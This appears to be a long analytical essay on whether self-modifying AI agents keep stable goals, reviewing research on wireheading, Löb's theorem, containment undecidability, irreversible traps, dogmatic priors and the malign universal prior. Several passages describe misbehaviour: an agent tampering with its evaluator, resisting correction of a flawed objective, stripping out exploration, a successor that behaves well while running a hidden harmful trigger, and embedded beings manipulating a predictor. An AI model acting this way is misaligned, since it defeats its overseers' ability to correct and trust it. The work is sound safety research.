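The agent's next action depends on how it evaluates the future. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and honest play would earn an average of 0.5 per step, then honest play is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

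Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. Typing the command is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 to such an agent, so it does so and then has no reason to play well. They prove that permanently setting utility to its maximum is always an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent.

A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. It foresees that after typing the command, it would be content with any move. If careless moves would earn only 0.1 per step, typing the command is worth 1 by its present utility function and playing on is worth 5, so the agent leaves the bug alone.

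An agent needs to judge outcomes by its present utility function and correctly predict how changing its code would affect its later actions. The agent that Everitt and colleagues call ignorant does the first, but assumes that it will keep choosing actions in the same way whatever it does to its code. It therefore sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, and might wreck itself by accident.

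Hibbard proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues later showed that a realistic agent does not need this rule. Even if it breaks ties at random, every policy it adopts will keep choosing actions that are optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. The designer also does not have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

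The hedonistic agent is a problem for Clark's remedy. If a mind can replace its top goal, it needs a standard for deciding when to do so and what to choose instead. If it picks whichever goal would leave it most satisfied, it has a reason to switch to a trivial goal at once, even while its present work is going well, but if it judges new goals by its present one, it will hardly ever switch. Clark needs a third standard that lets a mind drop hopeless goals and keep good ones, and it isn't clear where such a standard would come from for a top goal.

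A realistic agent can still go wrong. It might leave its utility function alone but tamper with the chess program so that every position looks like a win. If its designers made a mistake in the objective, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its objective gradually, it may turn itself into an agent that stops learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying things at random, since random trials usually lower expected utility in the short run. If a designer adds boredom to make it explore, it might remove that too.

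The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what every possible piece of code will do.

### When a possible environment stops responding

Endless computations do not delay AIXI's choice of actions, at least in theory, but they affect the values it assigns to those actions. Suppose four equally weighted programs fit the history so far. Two of them predict that the next input will be 0, one predicts 1, and the last runs forever without producing another output. The probability of 0 is then 1/2 and the probability of 1 is 1/4, with the remaining 1/4 assigned to no input.

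Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can identify all the silent programs. The designer therefore can't, in general, remove them and rescale the others, as one might want to do here by dropping the silent program and rescaling the rest to 2/3 and 1/3. Some probability is missing from the agent's beliefs as a result, and the designer has to decide what this means.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of an agent's possible next inputs sum to less than 1, as the probability of death. This is reasonable because an agent that receives no further input can take no further action. They prove that an agent like AIXI treats death exactly as it would treat entering a state where it gets a reward of 0 forever. The objective doesn't need to specify this value, because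 the sum of rewards stops growing once the inputs stop.

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can when the agent is able to die. Suppose an agent can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 at each. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so it chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, though they admit that a suicidal agent would pose risks of its own.

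AIXI also has to learn about death by observing only its own survival. Suppose each step carries a 50 per cent chance of death. Every time AIXI survives, the hypothesis that describes this risk correctly loses half its weight relative to an otherwise identical hypothesis on which AIXI can't die. After ten steps, the relative weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows eventually approaches zero, however large the real risk is. But if it has always stayed away from the edge of a cliff, it may still believe that jumping would kill it.

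Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability matches a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may just be a bad hypothesis that has run out of predictions. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance, so it could belong to any continuation. To choose an action, their agent evaluates each policy by the worst continuation.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a 50 per cent chance that no further input arrives, including the reward for that step. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^-t, so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1.

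If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, because the agent reaches its t-th reward with probability 2^-t. If it means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 at each step, since that is the lowest reward in the environment. Including these rewards adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3. An agent therefore prefers the safe action if it interprets missing probability as death and the risky action if it interprets it as ignorance, even though the rewards and evidence are the same in both cases.

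The table shows what happens if the designer subtracts 1 or 2 from every reward:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2, read as death | Always action 2, read as ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | −2/3 |

On the death reading, the agent switches from the safe action to the risky one as soon as the designer subtracts 1 from the rewards. On the ignorance reading, action 2 is always better by 1/3, because the worst case shifts along with the other rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, as in the middle row, so the difference doesn't appear under the usual choice of rewards between 0 and 1.

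Neither reading is always safe. If the missing probability is a risk of death, an agent that treats it as ignorance will take the risky action and soon die. An agent that treats it as death will give up real rewards to avoid a nonexistent danger if the missing probability reflects only faulty hypotheses. Specifying every reward therefore doesn't fully determine what the agent will prefer, since this also depends on how it treats computations that never produce an answer.

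The ignorance reading has a clear mathematical advantage. If utility is continuous, never negative and can itself be approximated from below, one can approximate the value of the best policy from below by dovetailing the calculations for all policies and tracking the highest value so far. On the death reading, this can fail when some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, and they don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst. They suggest that a better-founded way of redistributing the missing probability might replace both readings.

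## The objection that goal preservation cannot be verified

An agent that judges every change to itself by its present goal must also know what each change will do, as Everitt and colleagues assumed it does. This requirement leads to another halting-based argument against stable goals, one that doesn't require the agent to get stuck. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it will pursue the same goal as the agent that builds it. An agent that keeps rewriting itself therefore seems bound either to accept a bad successor eventually or to stop improving. Interleaving doesn't solve this directly, because it only schedules computations and can't provide the missing test.

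### From halting to goals

Suppose an agent wants the digits of pi printed forever, and has a program C that decides, for every possible successor, whether it will do this. For any program T, there is a successor that alternates between a step of printing pi and a step of running T. If T ever halts, the successor prints only zeros from then on. This successor serves the goal forever exactly when T never halts, so C would let the agent determine whether any program halts. That would solve the halting problem, so C can't exist.

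This successor works by dovetailing. Dovetailing lets an agent do useful work during an endless computation, but it also lets a program behave perfectly for years while running a hidden trigger in the background.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used a similar construction to argue that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent machine. They describe a program that runs another program, T, in isolation and then runs a routine that harms people, so it does harm exactly when T halts. A test that could sort all harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem. They define containing a machine as stopping it when there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. They conclude that containment is impossible because it would require such a test.

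Alfonseca and colleagues get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one machine by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a system with such restrictions couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

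The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, disputed this in 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that engineers need to understand the particular program they have written, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem, and researchers have verified that an operating system was correctly implemented. Designers could also avoid the assumption about simulating any machine by building an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program too, but has reasons for choosing which ones. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

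One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports CSER. To show how hard it is to determine whether a program halts, they cited about 40 five-state Turing machines that researchers believed, but had not proved, would never halt. Blanchard and colleagues have since determined whether each five-state machine halts, although the general halting problem remains undecidable.

CSER goes too far, though, in suggesting that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is easy to write, and nobody knows whether it will halt. An agent that does mathematics would run many such programs.

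Running arbitrary programs need not put a system's goal at risk. Levin's search can run any program, so it meets the assumption Alfonseca and colleagues make. Yet one can see from its code that the candidate programs only return outputs and that the checker never changes. The pi-printing successor's goal depends on whether T halts only because someone designed the successor that way.

### Building from verified parts

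In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) call a system aligned if all its outputs pass a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. No program can decide for every system whether it is aligned in this sense, for the same reason that no program can decide halting. They accept this result and try to work around it.

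Their alternative is to start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, each layer of a simple neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so a network with any finite number of layers always halts.

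If a network always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and judge every output. For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, this would take more than 10^3,000 runs. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, in which the judge examines each output as the system produces it and replaces any that fails with a default that passes. This works for every system that halts, even if no one understands the system well, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge.

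The guarantee also weakens when a language model runs in a loop, as it does in an AI agent. Each output may pass the judge while the sequence does something the judge never evaluated, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter or a similar mechanism that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study each one.

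The claim that a system's other properties become decidable once it is sure to halt is true if the size of its inputs is also limited, but not in general. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 means deciding whether T halts. So an agent can make every decision on time and still have long-run behavior that no general test can determine. Limiting the agent's whole lifetime avoids this problem, but also rules out goals such as printing the digits of pi forever.

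### Searching for a program together with its proof

An agent can also consider successors that don't come from a fixed set of parts, as long as each comes with a proof. It goes through all pairs of a program and a proposed proof, and switches only if the proof shows that the program will serve the present objective at least as well as the agent's current software. Each proof check ends, and if the agent divides its time among the pairs as Levin's search does, no pair blocks the others.

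The Gödel machine is a design of this kind. Such a search doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because it never has to classify every program. It eventually finds every successor that has a proof, and it never finds a proof for any other program, good or bad. If its axioms are true, it never accepts a bad successor.

The agent will therefore reject some good successors. Suppose T is a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the successor that prints pi while running T will print pi forever, but an agent that reasons from ZF can't prove this, so it rejects the successor. The agent loses nothing in this case, because it can delete T and get a program that prints the same digits faster and is easy to verify. A large neural network is more worrying, because it may work very well without anyone being able to prove much about it,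 and there may be no simpler version to use instead.

The agent could also look for evidence that is easier to get. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, so the agent can always check whether a successor contains an exact copy of the agent's own checker. It would still need a proof that the rest of the successor uses that checker.

Hibbard also argues that a proof about a goal in the outside world rests on assumptions about how likely different environments are, and that these assumptions are partly arbitrary. Even conclusions drawn from past observations depend on the agent's memory being reliable. A proof that a successor will keep people safe therefore depends on a whole theory of the world, whereas a proof that it will print pi requires few assumptions beyond working hardware.

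In the online exchange *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposed requiring a safety proof for every modification and thought that rejecting modifications that could not be proved safe would not be very restrictive. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the institute where Yudkowsky worked, had started from this strategy. MIRI was studying a different difficulty, which arises even when the successor is a copy of the agent itself.

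### Löb's theorem

In mathematics one normally takes a proof of a statement as sufficient reason to believe it. One might expect a proof system to be able to prove this about itself, at least in the form "if this system proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows how rarely it can. For any proof system S that includes ordinary arithmetic, and any statement φ:

If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", then S proves φ.

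So S can vouch for its own proofs of φ only if it already proves φ outright.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ". Add "φ is false" to S. The enlarged system can then prove that S does not prove φ. If S does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to S can't create a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to S leads to a contradiction, S proves φ.

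### Why an agent can't vouch for its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show what this means for an agent that acts on proofs. Their agent has a safe default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. It also has a clever component, the suggester, that it doesn't fully trust. The suggester can propose a different action along with a proof in S that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof passes a check, and otherwise takes the default.

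Anyone who believes that S proves only true statements can see that this agent always does at least as well as its default. Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design. It can prove from the successor's code that the successor will always take either its default action or an action that S proves is at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its default, the agent must also infer "this action is at least as good" from "S proves that this action is at least as good".

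The agent reasons in S too, so Löb's theorem applies. If S could prove, for every action, that the action is at least as good as the default whenever S proves it is, then S would also prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including the disastrous ones. A sound system can't prove this, so the agent can't complete the argument, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The agent may be unable to justify even an obviously safe rewrite, for the same reason that S can't prove its own consistency.

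An agent can't check each of a smarter successor's future decisions instead of trusting its proofs in general, because an agent that could predict everything the successor will do would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in a later paper, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents. They doubt that real agents will act entirely on formal proofs, but regard proofs as the best available model of how to reason about a mind whose decisions one can't foresee. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly argues that approving a single decision by another agent is easier than giving it general permission to act, which requires affirming in advance every judgement it might make.

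CSER's distinction between particular and arbitrary programs therefore doesn't help here, because the agent is considering one particular program that it understands completely and still can't prove that the program's reasoning is sound. The limits of real computers don't remove the problem either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed.

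### The danger of trusting too much

An agent's proof system becomes inconsistent if it includes an axiom by which the agent trusts any successor that uses the same system. Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of what can go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is fine. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

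Every decision in this story takes a limited time, and the agent never changes its objective. It fails because it trusts its successors to do what it is now putting off. An agent that reasons from standard axioms avoids this mistake because of the Löbian obstacle. Since it can't prove that its later self will press the button, it presses the button now. A good solution to the obstacle has to let the agent approve safe rewrites without letting it delay forever.

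### Partial remedies

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced the problem with a sequence of agents that each approve the construction of a very similar one, like identical tiles covering a floor. One of its remedies uses a series of proof systems. S0 is ZFC, S1 adds the assumption that whatever S0 proves is true, S2 adds the same assumption about S1, and so on. An agent that reasons in S7 can trust a successor that reasons in S6, because S7 includes the assumption that whatever S6 proves is true.

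The agent can use this argument only seven times before its successors reach S0. It could start at S1,000,000 instead, but every successor would still have weaker axioms than its parent, and the last one could not justify building another. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this solution satisfactory.

A more promising result uses an infinite ascending sequence of systems. Each system proves only true statements and can prove that the next is reliable for a limited class of claims, so the agent can justify rewriting itself indefinitely. These claims say that something holds at every time, and a calculation can check each time separately. One example is "the AI does not destroy the world up to time t", for every t.

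Comparisons of reward fit this form if later rewards count for less and everything involved is computable. Suppose each reward is at most 1 and the reward at step t is multiplied by 2^-t. After ten steps, the remaining rewards can add at most 1/1,024 in total. A new action is then at least as good as the default exactly when, at every step, what it has earned so far plus the most it could still earn is at least what the default has earned so far. Checking this at any one step takes a finite calculation.

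This agent can't procrastinate forever either. If it did, its first decision to wait would depend on a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing the button. That claim would be false, and the agent's system proves only true statements.

A claim that something will happen eventually does not have the required form, so the remedy doesn't cover an agent that only wants an exception to Goldbach's conjecture to turn up at some point. That objective was also the strongest example for Clark's argument.

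Later designs are meant to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox in general. *Vingean Reflection* mentions two, model polymorphism and the consistency waterfall, that technically solve both problems, though researchers don't regard either as definitive. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless delay. It gives an example where self-trust succeeds, but "for rather fragile reasons".

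*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the account of belief instead. Deriving Löb's theorem requires, among other things, that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper's logic drops this requirement, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. Dropping it is reasonable for an agent with imperfect information, but an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of an ordinary proof system can't do so, because whenever such a system proves a statement, it can also prove that it has proved it. Blocking Löb's theorem also only removes an obstacle to trusting a successor, and the agent still needs positive grounds for that trust.

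### Trust without proof

People trust each other without formal proofs, so perhaps agents could rely on probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility has no incentive to modify its later self.

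Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation one is in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every situation, in a single calculation. Suppose that only outward behaviour affects utility, so an agent is never punished for how it thinks. Then any policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as one with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this very satisfying, because all the decisions come from one calculation and so no part of the agent has to trust another.

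Another version chooses each action separately, so each choice depends on how much it trusts itself to choose well at other times. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes its second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other self presses red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn more, and this gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

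Demski and colleagues prove that if such coordination failures don't arise, and several other assumptions hold, the agent again never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know only that the same decision rule will choose its later actions, not what those actions will be. This result fits the Vingean principle better than the one for complete policies, but its assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also never underestimate how good its future choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move.

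The agent also has to reason about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues for this, but say it isn't computationally feasible. Fallenstein and Soares say the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form in a probabilistic system, which appears to be this same framework. Replacing proofs with probabilities avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but an agent can still trust its later selves too much.

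Demski and colleagues also expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in better theorems. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can't fully learn this about a permanent change, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

### Beliefs about unfinished computations

A realistic version of such a theorem would have to cover agents that haven't yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and revises them as the computation continues.

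A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the argument assumes that the bookmaker knows every logical consequence of the bettor's beliefs. No real reasoner could avoid losing to such a bookmaker, who would already know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the axioms. Logical induction requires only that the reasoner not be easy to exploit, where ease depends on how complicated the betting strategy is to describe and how much computation it needs.

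Logical induction is a serious answer to Clark's claim that nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes of a Goldbach search. A logical inductor's probabilities are meaningful because bets based on them are hard to exploit. However, any particular estimate may still be far from the truth, and the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

Those arbitrary early beliefs cause trouble for an agent that tries to act as its earliest self would have wanted. Demski and Martín Soto had already built a version of updateless decision theory on logical induction, but it was not very good and yielded no theorem about trust. *Understanding Trust* lists further conditions that might be enough, and presents them as conjectures.

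### Accurate systems that can't answer

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) presents the most recent result of this kind. It argues that no AI system can be safe, trusted and as capable as humans at once. This might seem to make the verification problem much worse, but "safe" here means only that the system never makes a false claim; it may answer "don't know". The revised version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, calls this property accuracy. People trust a system, in this sense, if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

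The proof adapts the usual argument about halting. A program queries the system A about whether the program itself will halt, then loops forever if A answers yes and halts otherwise. An accurate A therefore can't answer yes, so the program halts. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never answer that the program halts, so A does not reason at human level.

The result also holds for questions with a time limit. For any N, there is a program that people who trust A can easily prove won't halt within N steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A itself runs for almost N steps. The problem remains if A can give probabilities. If A always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, some program halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but A never gives an answer about it.

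The revised version extends the theorem from halting to other aspects of a program's behaviour, provided that A always finishes and that running A does not produce the behaviour being tested. This can be applied to goals such as printing pi forever. Suppose a successor runs A to check whether it will print pi forever, then prints zeros if A outputs yes and pi otherwise. An accurate A can't output yes, so the successor prints pi forever. People who trust A therefore know that this is a good successor, even though A can't confirm it.

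Like an agent that searches for proofs, an agent that relied on A would therefore miss a good successor, but it would not accept a bad one, and its objective would not change. The theorem does not depend on whether A's goals are fixed, so it also applies to a mind that can drop its goals.

The people in this argument do better than A only because they assume that A is accurate. If A could prove its own accuracy, it could follow the same reasoning and answer yes, and that answer would be false. Löb's theorem similarly prevents a sound proof system from proving its own soundness. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also answer the question, but it would face a similar question about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

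### Settling for roughly the same goal

An agent might not need a guarantee that its goal will stay exactly the same. In 2020 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered an agent whose goal includes improving that goal in keeping with its original spirit. Each improved goal contains the same instruction, so the agent keeps revising its goal, and Goertzel asked whether the revisions would eventually become small.

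To make this precise, he described the limit of the series as a goal that contains itself, using a version of set theory that allows this, and sketched a way to measure the distance between goals. He found it plausible that the series converges, and compared it to drawing the Koch snowflake by repeatedly adding smaller triangles to the sides of a larger one. The first few drawings look quite different, but by the hundredth the changes are tiny.

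Goertzel called his conclusions highly tentative, and they are not very reassuring about human values. An agent far along in the series might keep its goal almost unchanged from then on. But he knew of no reason why the early steps, which would start from something like human goals, couldn't lead to completely different ones.

Small changes to a goal can add up over many rewrites, even if each change is smaller than the last. If the first rewrite shifts the goal by one unit, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, the total shift could exceed 14 units after a million rewrites and keep growing without limit. If each shift is instead half the previous one, the total stays below two units. The risk of rare large errors also accumulates. An agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining its goal at each rewrite has only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping it through a billion rewrites.

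The agent also needs a measure of distance that reflects what matters about the goal. Karazoupis's faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture means the same as the real one in school algebra, but it was trivial to satisfy in Lean.

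## The objection from acting inside the world

Levin's search can stop any program, clear its workspace and start another as though the first had never run. Its guarantee depends on a scheduler being able to pause programs and resume or restart them, and on one program's run not disturbing another's. An agent acting in the world often can't rely on either condition. It can't pause a jump halfway down, and if it alternates steps towards a town in the north and a town in the south, it reaches neither. Interleaving may therefore handle every endless computation and still fail to keep such an agent's behaviour in line with its goal.

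### Choices that can't be undone

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 every day forever, and the other to a reward of 0 every day forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses an environment of this kind and calls the two outcomes heaven and hell. The agent can try only one door, whereas a search on a computer could try each door in a separate run and keep the better result, using about twice the computation of a single run.

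*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows why being smarter doesn't help the agent, using two environments that differ only in whether the left or the right door is bad. Suppose the agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and let p be the probability that it chooses the left door. On average, it loses a share p of all possible reward if the left door is bad, and a share 1 − p if the right door is bad. One of these shares must be at least half, so in one of the two environments the average loss is at least 500 days' worth of reward after 1,000 days and at least 1,000 days' worth after 2,000. The agent cannot recover any of this loss through later learning.

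Trying actions at random makes matters worse. The same paper points out that learning algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. If one action in ten is fatal and an agent picks an action at random on one step in a hundred, its risk of dying at each step is 1 in 1,000, so it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 steps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general version of this. An asymptotically optimal agent's performance eventually approaches the best possible in any computable environment. Such an agent must try everything again and again, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. In most settings,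 an agent that can't destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. The proof for the strongest kind of optimality assumes that the agent never reaches a situation where it is sure of nearly maximal rewards forever, since it could then stop exploring.

This objection threatens the stability of the agent's behaviour. An agent locked behind the wrong door still has its objective and may reason about it flawlessly, but it can no longer do anything to serve that objective. Clark's remedy of boredom doesn't help, because the door stays locked whether or not the agent can change its goal. Boredom might even do harm, since a bored agent tries more doors and so has more chances to get trapped.

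One way defenders of fixed goals can improve the design is to give the agent something like the cleared workspace that Levin's search has. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that simulated agents learned significantly better policies overall when the simulation returned them to a starting position at random, about once in 1,000 steps, because this moved them out of bad states. Such resets are often impractical outside a simulation, so *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to undo what the first has done. On a task where a robot has to swing a ball into a cup, an agent with this second policy learned to catch the ball without outside resets, while an agent that only practised the task did not. But a learned reset can't undo irreversible changes. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains agents to recognise irreversible states and call for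 a human when stuck, though they will inevitably enter some of those states while learning which ones they are.

The other improvement is to ask before acting. One question to someone who knows the doors would save the agent from all the losses above. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* adds a special action that hands a decision to an adviser, and proves a limit on the agent's losses when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. The agent still has to decide when to ask, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes, and asking every time would leave every decision to the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent follow an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and consult a mentor in unfamiliar ones. Under standard assumptions, its average loss per step and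 the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero, even with infinitely many states. The objective stays fixed in all of these designs, but the ones that ask for help need a mentor who already knows where the traps are.

### A belief that rules out looking

AIXI can get stuck in poor behavior without running into any non-halting computation. It weights possible environments by program length, which depends on the programming language. In pure prediction, changing the language adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that for an agent that acts, a bad choice of language can do permanent damage.

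Suppose AIXI would receive a reward of 0.1 at each step for pulling the left lever and 1 for pulling the right. We add one environment to its ordinary beliefs, with 100 times the weight of all those beliefs together. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary beliefs predict for as long as AIXI pulls the left lever, but after a single pull of the right lever, the reward is 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior.

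While the agent pulls the left lever, both sets of predictions are identical, so nothing it sees can change the ratio of 100 to 1. Pulling the right lever is worth at most 1 × 1/101, or about 0.0099, because the agent assigns probability 100/101 to getting nothing. Staying with the left lever is worth 0.1. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever forever, which is optimal given its beliefs. The same construction works if "always pull left" is replaced by any computable policy from which the agent expects more reward than some small threshold. The designer of the prior can set this threshold as low as they like.

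In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing. In an environment where the agent moves between states, AIXI can "get stuck in any loop that provides nonzero expected rewards." Such a loop is closer to Clark's picture of a mind that endlessly repeats something pointless than anything the halting problem produces.

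Leike and Hutter also weaken one argument for AIXI, Hutter's result that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that every policy has this property, including one that does nothing. If a rival policy ever acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy forever from that point on and punishes the rival.

Leike and Hutter call the languages behind the dogmatic prior unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language that would exclude them. For a ratio of 100 to 1, programs from the ordinary language also need only about 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, extends the theorem to any Bayesian mixture over the same class of environments, so other agents that learn by reweighting hypotheses are vulnerable too.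 The dogma depends on a threat of permanent punishment. If the agent considers only environments in which it can always get back to where it was, and cares enough about the distant future, it eventually learns to act optimally.

AIXI's objective does not change in any of this, so the damage is again to the stability of its behaviour. The problem is its beliefs, and an agent that could drop its top goal but had the same beliefs would be just as likely to avoid the right lever. A push to explore would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks a possible environment at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts as if it were the real one. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the agent would ignore the dogma about once in every 101 draws. Boredom could also make it explore, and a designer can add either without making the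 objective changeable.

Exploration brings back the problem of traps that an agent can't escape. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible from whatever situation it is in, regardless of the programming language. To do this, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by falling into a trap, because doing as well as possible in a trap is easy. An agent can avoid getting stuck in bad habits or avoid traps, but apparently no general rule avoids both. A mentor may help here as well. An agent that sees someone else pull the right lever unharmed has evidence against its belief that the lever is deadly, unless its prior makes the lever deadly only for the agent itself.

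### Programs with aims of their own

A search over all programs runs some that model whole worlds, and some of those worlds might contain intelligent beings. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could manipulate anyone who relies on the universal prior, which AIXI uses and which gives a program of length l a weight of 2^-l. Xu (2020) sets out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A very short program can specify the laws of a simple universe and a rule for reading output from it, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. If life evolves there, it may spread and gain control of whatever the rule reads. Its inhabitants might then reproduce the data that some predictor elsewhere has seen so far, so that the predictor comes to rely on their output, and send a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

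The intelligence adds no bits to the program, because it evolves instead of being written in. A hypothesis that describes the data's true source has to specify both our universe and the location of the camera that supplies the data. If this took 400 bits and the manipulators' program took 390, their program would have 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight.

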